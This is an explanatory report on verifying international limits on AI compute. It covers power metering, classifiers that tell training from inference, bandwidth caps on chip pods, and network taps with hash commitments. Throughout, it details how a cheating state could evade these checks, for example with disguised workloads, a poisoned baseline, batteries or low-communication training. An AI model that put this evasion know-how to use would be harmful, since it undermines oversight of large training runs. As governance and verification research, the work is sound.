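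Suppose a declared run requires 100 units of calculation and the chips perform 130. The Prover might have used the extra 30 to repeat calculations and save memory, or to do something else. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much repetition an agreement allows. A complete ban would remove this ambiguity but make training considerably less efficient. The method suits inference better because inference normally involves no such repetition.

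A Prover can also exploit differences between servers. For example, one server might be able to do 100 units of task A or 200 of task B with the same energy, while a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The Prover declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but runs each task on the server that does it more efficiently and completes 200 units of each. The energy used matches the declaration, but half the work is hidden. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting declarations that assign work to servers this inefficiently.

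A chip's power use rises and falls in different patterns for different kinds of work. The Verifier can record the pattern and count only the hours that match the declared work, without needing to know the exact utilisation. But a Prover might be able to compress the declared work into fewer hours while preserving its pattern. Baker and colleagues recommend research into whether that is possible.

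### How much hidden work an energy meter can rule out

Wasil and colleagues (2024) thought that a fairly accurate energy reading could give a reasonable estimate of how many operations a site had performed, although they called for more research. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the idea against a Prover that tries to make the reading misleading, and found that energy alone sets only a weak limit on covert compute.

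The energy used per operation varies widely. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, a 32-bit operation could use almost 25 times as much energy as an 8-bit one in the most extreme comparison. Energy use also depends on the values being processed, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors. A Prover could therefore do its declared work with little energy, claim that the work needed much more, and use the difference for hidden work.

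Kimpson and colleagues derived a limit on the hidden work, *β*, as a share of everything the chip could do in the declared number format. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*β* = the smaller of [*h*(*a* − *b*) + *e*] / *c* and (1 − *h*)*g*.

The first expression is the energy limit. The declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, and each of its operations uses between *b* and *a* of energy. The term *e* covers uncertainty about the power the chip draws when it is not calculating, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The second expression is the capacity limit, because hidden work must fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The factor *g* accounts for the possibility that hidden work uses a faster number format.

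For declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit work, the measurements gave *a* = 2.19, *b* = 1.10, *c* = 0.51 and *e* = 0.13, all in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so *g* = 2. The Verifier's worst case is when the declared work uses 42% of the chip. The energy limit is then (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 1.16, and the capacity limit is also 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. The Verifier therefore cannot use the meter to rule out an amount of hidden work larger than the chip's entire 16-bit capacity.

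This figure assumes that the Prover achieves every favourable condition at once, which may be impossible. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without increasing its total energy use. The cheapest hidden operations in their calculation also multiplied zeros, which would be useless for training a model. The limit falls sharply if the Verifier can rule out some of the Prover's options:

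| What the Verifier can establish, cumulatively | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the AI calculations in the test | 0.071 |
| The chip was busy throughout, so it never drew as little power as a cold one | 0.059 |

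If the last figure applied to a site with 50,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the output of about 3,000 chips, which would be a useful limit. With only the first two rows, it could equal the output of 17,000 chips. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to whole sites, where the Prover can also choose how to divide work among chips.

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to check that yet. Without it, rerunning the work lowers the limit only to about 1. An antenna near the rack might pick up the clock's radio signal, but Kimpson and colleagues leave this to future work. They also used the chip's internal energy counter instead of an external meter and could not vary the clock themselves. An external meter would add errors, so the figures are more likely to overstate than understate what a real Verifier could do.

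### Telling training from inference

An agreement might allow a company to serve its existing models while limiting the training of new ones. A verifier would then want to know what kind of work the chips are doing as well as how much. Researchers published several experiments on this question in 2026.

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. In each training step, the chips run data through the model, work backwards to find out how each weight should change, and then update the weights. The update spends much of its time moving data, so power drops for a moment. When thousands of chips train together, they also pause about once a second to exchange results. Inference only runs data through the model, and requests from many users make its power draw less regular.

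Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia chips. They recorded nine quantities, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. A statistical classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the previous classifier and could, for example, train only when that copy judged training unlikely. Such tricks fooled the old classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of them, the new classifier caught 43–87% of the work disguised with tricks it had not seen. It recognised every trick in its training data. A Verifier would therefore benefit from keeping its classifier secret and updating it often.

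The Prover's own software reads these built-in sensors, so it could report false values. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a coil around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. The coil measured changes in current ten million times a second. In 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

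Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. They tested each with a classifier trained on the other three, and caught at least 99% of training under all but one. The exception mixed inference with brief updates using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. Detection fell to 48–88% for this disguise, but rose to at least 98% when they added a rule for detecting the dip in power during each update. LoRA is mainly used to adapt existing models, so this disguise threatens a ban on modifying models more than a limit on training large new ones.

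### Comparing power with recordings of permitted work

A classifier can fail when a Prover invents an untested disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work, and his program raised an alarm whenever the current differed too much from those recordings. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that he hid among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

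The method is weak because the Verifier has to make the recordings on the Prover's chips. If the Prover secretly trains a model during recording, the program learns to accept training as normal. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm level lasted about 28 minutes, and including 90 seconds of training in them completely hid one kind of disguised training. The program raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the Verifier would have had no warning. Recording permitted work on the Verifier's own chips would prevent this, but nobody has shown that the patterns carry over reliably from one chip to another.

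Kimpson counted one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The Verifier could ignore isolated alarms, because a large hidden run would affect thousands of chips at once. If false alarms occurred independently and each lasted ten seconds, only about 16 chips would be giving one at any moment. A software update could make false alarms coincide by changing the pattern on every chip at once. The experiment also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and a Prover that did not adapt its disguises to the detector.

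### Detecting training from a site's main meter

Installing one meter per building would be much easier than installing one coil per chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole data centre and looked for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. That rhythm drifts as some chips slow down, so they adapted a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches to track drifting signals. With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false alarm rate.

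The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter, which adds up energy over 15 minutes or an hour, would not show the rhythm.

Large variations in the amount of work per step were the only one of the study's eight kinds of disguise that often defeated the method. The best version hid 73% of five-minute periods, but a Verifier who watched for a full day would still catch 87% of the runs. Small-scale tests suggested that this disguise would require 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28–69%. Even when a disguise works, the hidden project needs more chips or more time, which helps the Verifier.

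A Prover with enough money could use batteries instead. They would charge while the chips paused and discharge while the chips worked, so the meter would show a steady load and training would be no slower. Data centres may install batteries for innocent reasons, since large power swings can disturb the grid. A Verifier could respond by placing its meter between the batteries and the chips, or by metering the batteries, since they would charge and discharge in step with training.

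The method also detects other work with a regular rhythm, including some scientific calculations and large batches of inference. If the agreement allows training below some limit, the Verifier would also have to estimate the size of the run. The rhythm does not show this, so the estimate would have to come from the total energy and would have the same weaknesses as energy accounting. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the detector on measurements from a real data centre.

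### What power readings can reveal

Detailed power readings are useful to a spy for the same reasons they are useful to a Verifier. The power a chip draws depends partly on the numbers it multiplies, and in an AI model some of those numbers are the secret weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks that use power readings, explains that simply inspecting a power trace can reveal where one layer of a model ends and the next begins. Comparing many traces statistically can recover weights or parts of the input.

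Experts disagree about how serious a risk power readings pose to large models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights from power readings is harder than people think. A model's general design may be easier to steal. According to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), researchers recovered the structure of models from fairly coarse power and performance readings on two Nvidia chips, without physical access to them.

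Limiting the amount of data protects the Prover however skilled the attacker is. If each reading takes two bytes, a coil that takes ten million readings a second produces 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, it takes 14 hours to produce as much data as a model with a trillion parameters contains, at one byte per parameter. A site meter that takes two readings a second produces only four bytes a second, so it would need about 8,000 years. The meter also measures the combined power of thousands of chips, which hides most of the details of any one chip's work. The readings would still show when a company was training and roughly how busy its site was, which a competitor might like to know.

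Verifiers often need less detail than their sensors collect. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate by a factor of 256 with little loss of accuracy. A device could also analyse the readings on site and report only whether they match the declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine the records at the data centre under the Prover's supervision.

The sensors need not be exotic. Gargiulo and Kulp used a commercial probe, and a site meter is even simpler. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers still had to design or identify suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures, among other things. Experiments since then have made progress on sensing but have not addressed how to protect thousands of devices from tampering.

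Harack and colleagues' second premise, that much of the equipment AI depends on is very simple compared with a human being, therefore holds well for electricity. Two rival states could both take a current meter apart and understand how it works. But the simplest meters give the coarsest evidence. They can show that a building contains many working computers, or that a declared cluster was switched off when the Prover said it was. To find hidden work on a few thousand chips in a busy data centre, a Verifier needs either detailed readings, which the Prover has reason to refuse, or independent knowledge of what the chips were running.

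## Limiting how fast chips can exchange data

A power meter gives the Verifier evidence about work the chips have already done, whereas a limit on network speed discourages large training runs in advance by making them so slow that they are hardly worth attempting. This works because chips training a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips running a finished model mostly receive and send text.

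### Why training needs fast links

To train a large model quickly, developers usually put a copy on each of many groups of chips. Each group processes different data and calculates how every weight should change. Before the next step, the groups exchange these changes and average them to keep the copies identical. Each update contains a number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model.

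Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each number in the update takes 2 bytes. The update is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it depends on the link:

| Link speed | Time to send one update |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps. At 4.4 hours a step, sending the updates would take more than a century. Even 40 seconds a step is slow, so real clusters give each chip its own fast link, and the chips send different parts of the update at the same time.

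A page of text, by contrast, is about 3 kilobytes and crosses the slowest link in the table in 25 milliseconds. A model too big for one chip still needs fast links among the chips it is split across, but there may be only a few dozen of them.

### Fixed sets of chips

An agreement can use this difference by requiring the operator to divide its AI chips into sets, often called pods, with fast links inside each pod and only a slow link to everything outside. A pod can then generate text at full speed, but many pods cannot work together efficiently on one large training run.

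Harack and colleagues call this a "fixed set" policy. Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a version in January 2024 in which controls inside the chips allow fast communication only within the set. Harack and colleagues point out that network equipment could enforce the same limit, for example by connecting a few dozen chips to the outside through a single slow port.

Controls inside the chips are harder to undo, but only new chips would have them. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets among the features governments could require in exported chips. Limits in network equipment work with chips already in use, but the owner can rewire the equipment, so inspectors have to keep watching it.

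To check a pod, an inspector counts its chips, traces every cable that leaves it, and confirms that the only one in use runs through the approved slow port. Seals cover the unused ports on the switches, which pass data from one cable to another. Cameras watch the wiring between visits. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor the supply of slow equipment, since a Prover could install a cable that is faster than it looks. They suggest a metal enclosure around each pod to block hidden radio links.

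Inspecting network hardware is much simpler than examining software. A programmer can replace a program in seconds without leaving a visible trace, and the code may contain a company's most valuable secrets. An inspector can find an extra cable in the room without learning anything about the model. The speed limit also applies to every program, including future ones. However, many switches set their port speeds in software, so an inspector who reads "1 megabit" on such a switch is trusting its software. Engineers could avoid this by building the port from parts that cannot run faster than the limit.

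Random checks also work well because a large training run needs many pods. A site with 100,000 chips has about 780 pods of 128 chips each. A hidden project with 5,000 chips would need secret fast links to about 40 of them, and an inspector who examined 60 pods at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 40.

### How low the cap has to be

The link speed that a pod needs for training is roughly

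*b* = *S* / (*t* × *h* × *c*),

where *S* is the size of the update, *t* is the time one training step takes, *h* is the number of steps between exchanges and *c* is the factor by which the developer compresses the update. In ordinary training, *h* and *c* are both 1.

Scher and Thiergart estimated how much bandwidth training and inference need, using Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly on pods of 128 H100s, and each training step took about 6.2 seconds. At 2 bytes per weight, each pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. For inference, they used a test in which 16 chips read 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At that rate, a pod would read 40,000 tokens per second, which is 85 kilobytes per second at 17 bits per token. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

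They then assumed that a cheating Prover could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. To make even this kind of training about 100 times slower, they arrived at a cap of 1 megabit per second, or 125 kilobytes:

| Use of a 128-chip pod | Speed needed in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes per second |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13 megabytes per second |
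| Suggested cap | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Reading text for users | 85 kilobytes per second |

The cap is an illustration, and Scher and Thiergart say a real one would require detailed discussions with developers. The inference figure is especially uncertain because it comes from a small system. A faster pod could exceed 125 kilobytes per second in legitimate use, although compressing its text could keep it within the limit.

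Loading Llama 3.1 into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. This window would need close supervision, because a Prover could use it to exchange updates between pods. The slow link can carry about 22 gigabytes in 48 hours, while a window long enough to load the model would let through nearly 40 times as much. One exchange every 48 hours would be of limited use today, since about 28,000 training steps would pass between exchanges at Llama's pace. Even so, the Verifier would want to know what passed through the window, or at least to ensure that data could only go in.

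Scher and Thiergart rate the method as highly feasible within two years. The limit would have little effect on text services, but pods that produce pictures or video might not be able to send them fast enough, since a one-megabyte picture would occupy the whole link for eight seconds. They suggest reserving many pods for text and watching the others more closely.

### The draft treaty's article on chip use

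Article 7 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require member states to accept continuous verification of how declared clusters use their chips. The treaty's technical body could restrict the bandwidth between chips, or between the chips and the rest of the data centre, to separate permitted inference from forbidden training. It could also increase the delay on each link, or limit how fast chips calculate and which number formats they use. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

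The draft treaty leaves the speed limit to the technical body. It does give a figure of 25 gigabits per second, but uses it to define a cluster. Chips with faster links than this between their servers count as one cluster even if they are in different places, and the treaty covers clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose the figure because it is faster than ordinary internet connections. As a speed limit, it would do nothing to slow training, since it is 25,000 times the cap in the Llama example.

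Scher and colleagues write that low-bandwidth cables would effectively confine chips to inference "using the algorithms of 2025". Another article of their draft would restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities, to stop better algorithms from undoing this limit. That research was already well advanced when they published the draft in November 2025.

### Training that communicates rarely

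In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then share the total changes to their copies since the last exchange, combine them and continue from the result. Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold. Developers can reduce it further by rounding the numbers they send, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later exchange.

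These methods greatly weaken a moderate speed limit. In the trillion-weight example, an update compressed 100-fold is 20 gigabytes and takes under three minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. If the groups exchange updates every 100 steps and each step takes six seconds, they have ten minutes to send each one. At 1 megabit per second, sending an update would still take almost two days.

The copies diverge while they train separately, which makes the resulting model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports experiments with eight chips, a model of 1.5 billion weights and links of 100 megabits per second. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

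| Steps between exchanges | Time the chips spent computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.7 |
| 500 | 74% | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.2 |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run over the ordinary internet. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights. They worked separately for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates compressed more than 146-fold. With download speeds of at most 500 megabits per second and upload speeds of at most 110, each exchange took 70 seconds. The chips therefore spent 94.5% of their time computing, compared with 82% in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a model with 10 billion weights.

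On standard tests, Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained centrally on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* described Covenant-72B as the sort of model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was rather old-fashioned by 2026. Lidin and colleagues found that a version of Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model that another group was training over the internet, did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

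Large companies have their own reasons to improve these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent one broken chip from halting a whole training run at Google. The chips are split into groups that never wait for one another, and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. Models with up to 9 billion weights performed as well as conventionally trained ones. For a model with 5 billion weights, the method needed roughly 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training. A treaty that restricted this research would also restrict work that makes ordinary training more reliable.

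Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less computing than those for the leading models. It thought much larger internet runs were technically feasible, but doubted that their organisers could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A government that already owned enough chips would not face that obstacle.

### Lower caps and smaller sets

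A cap of 1 megabit per second would still have slowed Covenant-72B. If each exchange of updates took longer in proportion to the fall in upload speed, it would have lasted at least two hours after every 20 minutes of work. The run would then have taken about seven times as long, well short of the hundredfold delay Scher and Thiergart wanted. A Prover could also recover much of the lost time by exchanging updates less often and accepting a worse model.

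The slowdown would be greater for larger pods. Each participant's eight B200s were about as powerful as 18 H100s, so a pod of 128 H100s would finish the same 30 steps in under three minutes. It would then wait the same two hours, so the run would take more than 30 times as long as with the original links. A cap therefore has to be lower for smaller pods to slow them as much. A lower cap need not harm inference, because a smaller pod also handles less text.

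Scher and Thiergart think text could probably be compressed to less than one bit per token. At one bit, their pod would need only 5 kilobytes per second, and the Verifier could lower the cap by a further factor of about 25. They expect training to keep needing more bandwidth than text, but say the cap will have to change as methods improve.

Making the pods smaller would also help, since DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as reducing the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If this pattern continues, 5,000 H100s would need about twice the computation of a single cluster when split into 40 pods, and about 3.5 times the computation of a single cluster when split into 625 pods of eight. These are rough guesses, because the experiments covered far fewer groups.

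A small pod may also have too little memory for a large model. For example, eight H100s cannot hold Llama 3.1 at 2 bytes per weight. The Prover could split one model between pods. *Agora* (2026) reports that the developers of Pluralis-8B did this over the internet. But the pods would then have to send each other intermediate results for every token. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a large model split across 128 pods with 1-megabit links could process about 12 tokens per second. Even if the pods compressed the data 100-fold, processing would be about 2,000 times slower than in Meta's training of Llama 3.1.

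Speed limits at declared sites don't restrict training at undeclared ones. Each participant in training Covenant-72B needed only eight chips and an internet connection, so a state could spread 5,000 H100s over 625 buildings. Each building's chips would draw about 13 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes, and grid operators or analysts studying satellite images would probably not notice. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites works well, so they want verification to cover small data centres too. The draft treaty would require owners to move every cluster above its 16-H100 threshold into a declared facility. Finding the small clusters would still depend mainly on chip records and informants.

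### Reinforcement learning and generated text

A low cap slows the exchange of updates, but developers increasingly improve models in ways that depend less on that exchange. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference that pods can do separately, sending back only text.

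Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines produced attempts, and Epoch AI reports that this inference used four times as much computing as the training itself. The machines could work with a slightly outdated copy of the model while they waited for a new one.

The cap would still slow the delivery of new weights, which the pods need from time to time. At 2 bytes per weight, a model of this size is 64 gigabytes and would take about six days to send at 1 megabit per second. A Prover could send it much sooner during the full-speed window every 48 hours, which is another reason to supervise that window.

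A developer can avoid even this by having a finished model write training material for a new one, because the pods then never need new weights. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a 128-chip pod writes about 8,000 tokens per second and needs only 17 kilobytes per second to send them. A site with 780 such pods could produce more than 500 billion tokens a day without exceeding the cap. In a little over two days, it would write as much text as Covenant-72B was trained on. To an inspector who knew only how much data left each pod, this would look like an ordinary service for customers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their method could become ineffective if generating data came to make up most of the cost of training.

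Developers can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer. This requires no training, so a rule that separates training from inference does not affect it. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. That judgement becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

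### Rules that a cap can support

A speed limit best suits an agreement against very large training runs from scratch. An operator could declare a site inference-only and accept slow links between its pods, which would give a rival good reason to believe that the site was not training a leading model in the usual way. The limit has to apply site by site because it would also hinder permitted training and scientific calculations that use many chips.

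A low threshold is much harder to enforce. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. On the same assumptions, a pod of 128 would reach it in three months with no outside link, but would need 25 years for a run of 10^26 operations. Verifying the 10^24 threshold would require much smaller pods or some knowledge of what each pod was computing. So would verifying bans on reinforcement learning or on adapting existing models, because a single pod may be able to do either.

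Very small pods could also support a limit on the size of the models a company runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of four chips, which could not run the largest models efficiently. This would restrict inference directly but also make permitted services more expensive.

Slow links can also help keep a model's weights inside a data centre, but this requires a separate limit for the whole building. If 780 pods each sent 1 megabit per second, a thief who controlled them all could copy Llama 3.1 out in a little over two hours.

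An owner can remove slow network equipment almost as easily as install it. Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage, because states could relax the limit if large training runs became safe, and would find it easier to sign an agreement they could leave. But a state that left could have its pods working together again as soon as it replaced the equipment. For a rule meant to last decades, Scher and Thiergart would want something more permanent.

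## Recording what passes through the network

A cap limits how much data leaves a pod, but an inspector who knows only the amount cannot tell replies to customers from training material for a new model. A recording of the data would show the difference. It would also contain customers' conversations and company secrets, so no Prover would give it to a rival. In several proposals, the Prover therefore keeps the recording, and the Verifier keeps short codes that would expose any later change to it.

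### Hashes and commitments

The codes come from a hash function, a public recipe that turns any piece of data, whether a word or a whole film, into a number of fixed length. One of the most common, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. A tiny change in the input gives a completely different result:

| Input | First eight characters of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
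| hello | 2cf24dba |
| Hello | 185f8db3 |

Anyone who hashes the same input gets the same hash. Nobody knows how to find two inputs that share a hash, or how to recover an input from its hash except by guessing. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, so trial and error is hopeless.

These properties let a hash serve as a cryptographic commitment. Suppose a data centre sends the message "Run 12 stopped at step 5,000" on Monday, and the Verifier receives only its hash. On Friday the Verifier asks to see the message. If the Prover produces "Run 12 stopped at step 9,000", its hash will not match Monday's. The Verifier can be confident that a message with a matching hash is the original.

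A hash hides a message only if an outsider cannot guess it. If the message had to be "yes" or "no", the Verifier could hash both words and see which one matched. AI models choose each token from a list of about 200,000, so a separate hash for each token would also be easy to look up. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that one specialised chip, as fast as those that mine Bitcoin, could try 5 × 10^20 inputs a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the chip could recover any passage of fewer than seven tokens in that time. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or calculating one hash for every 100 packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Hashing 100 packets together looks safer, because a language model given the start of a conversation can often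 narrow the next token to far fewer than 1,000 choices.

### From a request to a check

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. A system based on commitments would work as follows:

1. The request enters the pod through an optical fibre, and the reply leaves the same way. A network tap, which is a device that copies or records the data on a link, receives a copy of both.
2. The tap hashes the packets in groups. It treats them all alike, whether they belong to the contract, another customer's question or a repair log.
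3. The Verifier receives the hashes and notes when each one arrives. The Prover stores the data, with a list of what each group contains and how the chips produced it.
4. Weeks later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the Prover has to supply the data behind them.
5. Computers in a data centre that both sides have inspected hash the data again. If the hashes match, the computers rerun the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded reply, and test whether the agreement allowed it.
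6. Both sides learn the verdict, and the data centre deletes the data without showing it to the Verifier.

A group of packets can start or end partway through a reply. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each group has 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one reply has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second. The Prover's list has to record this so that the Prover can reproduce exactly the data that the hash covers. Bigger groups leave fewer hashes to store, but each check takes longer. If one hash covered a whole month, checking it would mean rerunning a month's work.

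Random checks can find even a small amount of smuggled data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips could send out 200 million tokens a second, each in a packet of about 200 bytes. With 100 packets to a group, that makes 63 trillion groups a year. If the Prover secretly sent out a one-terabyte model in place of genuine replies, the model would fill about 50 million groups, fewer than one in a million of the year's total. To have a 95% chance of finding one of them, the Verifier would have to open 3.8 million groups, about as many as the site sends out in two seconds.

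A check can fail because of an equipment malfunction as well as cheating. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes three cases. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the Prover has failed. If the rerun gives a different reply, the Prover may have lied about the work, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the checking computers disagree with one another, they release no verdict and the two sides investigate. A cosmic ray can flip a bit and change a hash, so Cankaya wants states to measure how often such accidents happen and agree on a procedure for investigating them.

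### Where to record and where to check

Harack and colleagues call this approach verifiable networking. They propose recording traffic at the edge of the data centre, at the edge of each pod, or both. With both, a Prover would have to defeat the building's device and at least one pod's device to send data out unnoticed. The records would go to a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard. They could travel under two layers of encryption, with each side holding one key, so that neither could read them on the way. Only software would examine the records, so the rules have to be precise enough for a program to apply. Harack and colleagues also suggest building several such centres in different countries, so that a second centre could check the findings in an important case.

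Baker and colleagues propose looking further inside, with taps that would record a random sample of what servers, or possibly individual chips, send to one another, including the low-level programs that the chips run. The analysis could take place in a "trusted cluster" of computers that the Verifier supplies and operates. The Prover would control the surroundings to make sure that no cable, radio signal or visitor carried its secrets out.

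Cankaya's working paper puts the checking computers inside the Prover's site, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party would each provide a computer. All three would receive the same data and have to reach the same verdict before anything came out. A state with military secrets might find this easier to accept than sending records abroad. But the Verifier's computer would be in a building the Prover controls, so it would need constant guarding.

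| Proposal | Where it records | Where the checks take place |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Edge of the data centre, pods or both | Neutral data centre |
| Baker and colleagues | Between servers or chips, by random sample | Trusted cluster, on or off site |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Edge of the data centre | Separate checking facility |
| Cankaya's working paper | Edge of each pod or group of pods | Sealed area inside the Prover's site |

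### Devices simple enough to inspect

A tap can be simple because the difficult work happens later and elsewhere. It has to find where packets begin and end, calculate hashes and send them on, which requires no AI model and possibly no software. Engineers can build these functions into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer sets after manufacture, so a saboteur at the chip factory would not know in advance which circuit to attack. Twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit can process about 400 gigabits per second and take up about 13% of a mid-range FPGA that costs roughly $4,000.

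The splitter that copies the light is simpler still. Manufacturers make one common kind by fusing two glass fibres together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. The splitter has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The lack of electronics matters because, according to Cankaya's working paper, nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic devices that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely minimal chips.

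Baker and colleagues would have both sides use the same published design, watch the devices being made, scan them and take apart a random sample. But an FPGA could still contain a hidden circuit that these inspections missed, and a single corrupted tap could conceal a violation. The other designs therefore let each side check what the rival's device does.

Harack and colleagues suggest installing two independently designed devices that receive the same traffic and must produce the same commitments. Only the Prover's device would keep a copy of the data. If the commitments differed, at least one device would be faulty or compromised. A third device from a neutral party could help identify which one, and could alert everyone automatically.

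The Prover also needs to know that the Verifier's device sends out only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues place a splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes, so the Prover receives a copy of everything the Verifier receives. The Prover calculates the same hashes from its own records and compares them with the copy. Before the hashes leave, they pass through a Prover device that sends them at fixed times, because irregular timing could carry a message. Another splitter lets the Verifier's device confirm that the hashes came through unchanged.

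Some numbers in network traffic must be unpredictable to keep out hackers. Whoever chose them could use them to hide messages, so the Prover and the Verifier choose them together. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it, which commits the sender to that number without revealing it. Once both hashes have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them, writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 elsewhere. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. Neither side can adjust its number to suit the other's, because both committed before the reveal. The numbers used in practice would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them from their hashes.

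These safeguards leave a small gap because a dishonest device can send one bit of information with each deliberate error. Cankaya's working paper proposes an agreed limit on faults and an investigation of any device that exceeds it. It is still unclear how to send an alarm that a hostile state cannot block or forge.

### Cost, speed and prototypes

Recording at the edge is cheap because AI chips send little data to the outside world. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, estimates that a pod of 256 Nvidia chips writes about 385,000 tokens a second. With its formatting, each token takes up about 250 bytes, so the pod sends

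385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 megabytes per second,

or 0.77 gigabits. An ordinary network card can handle more than ten times as much. A site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times heavier, the taps would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the price of a $9.3 billion data centre. This does not include the guards and cameras needed to stop the Prover from running a cable around the taps. Cankaya also had no data on what real traffic at the edge of an AI data centre consists of.

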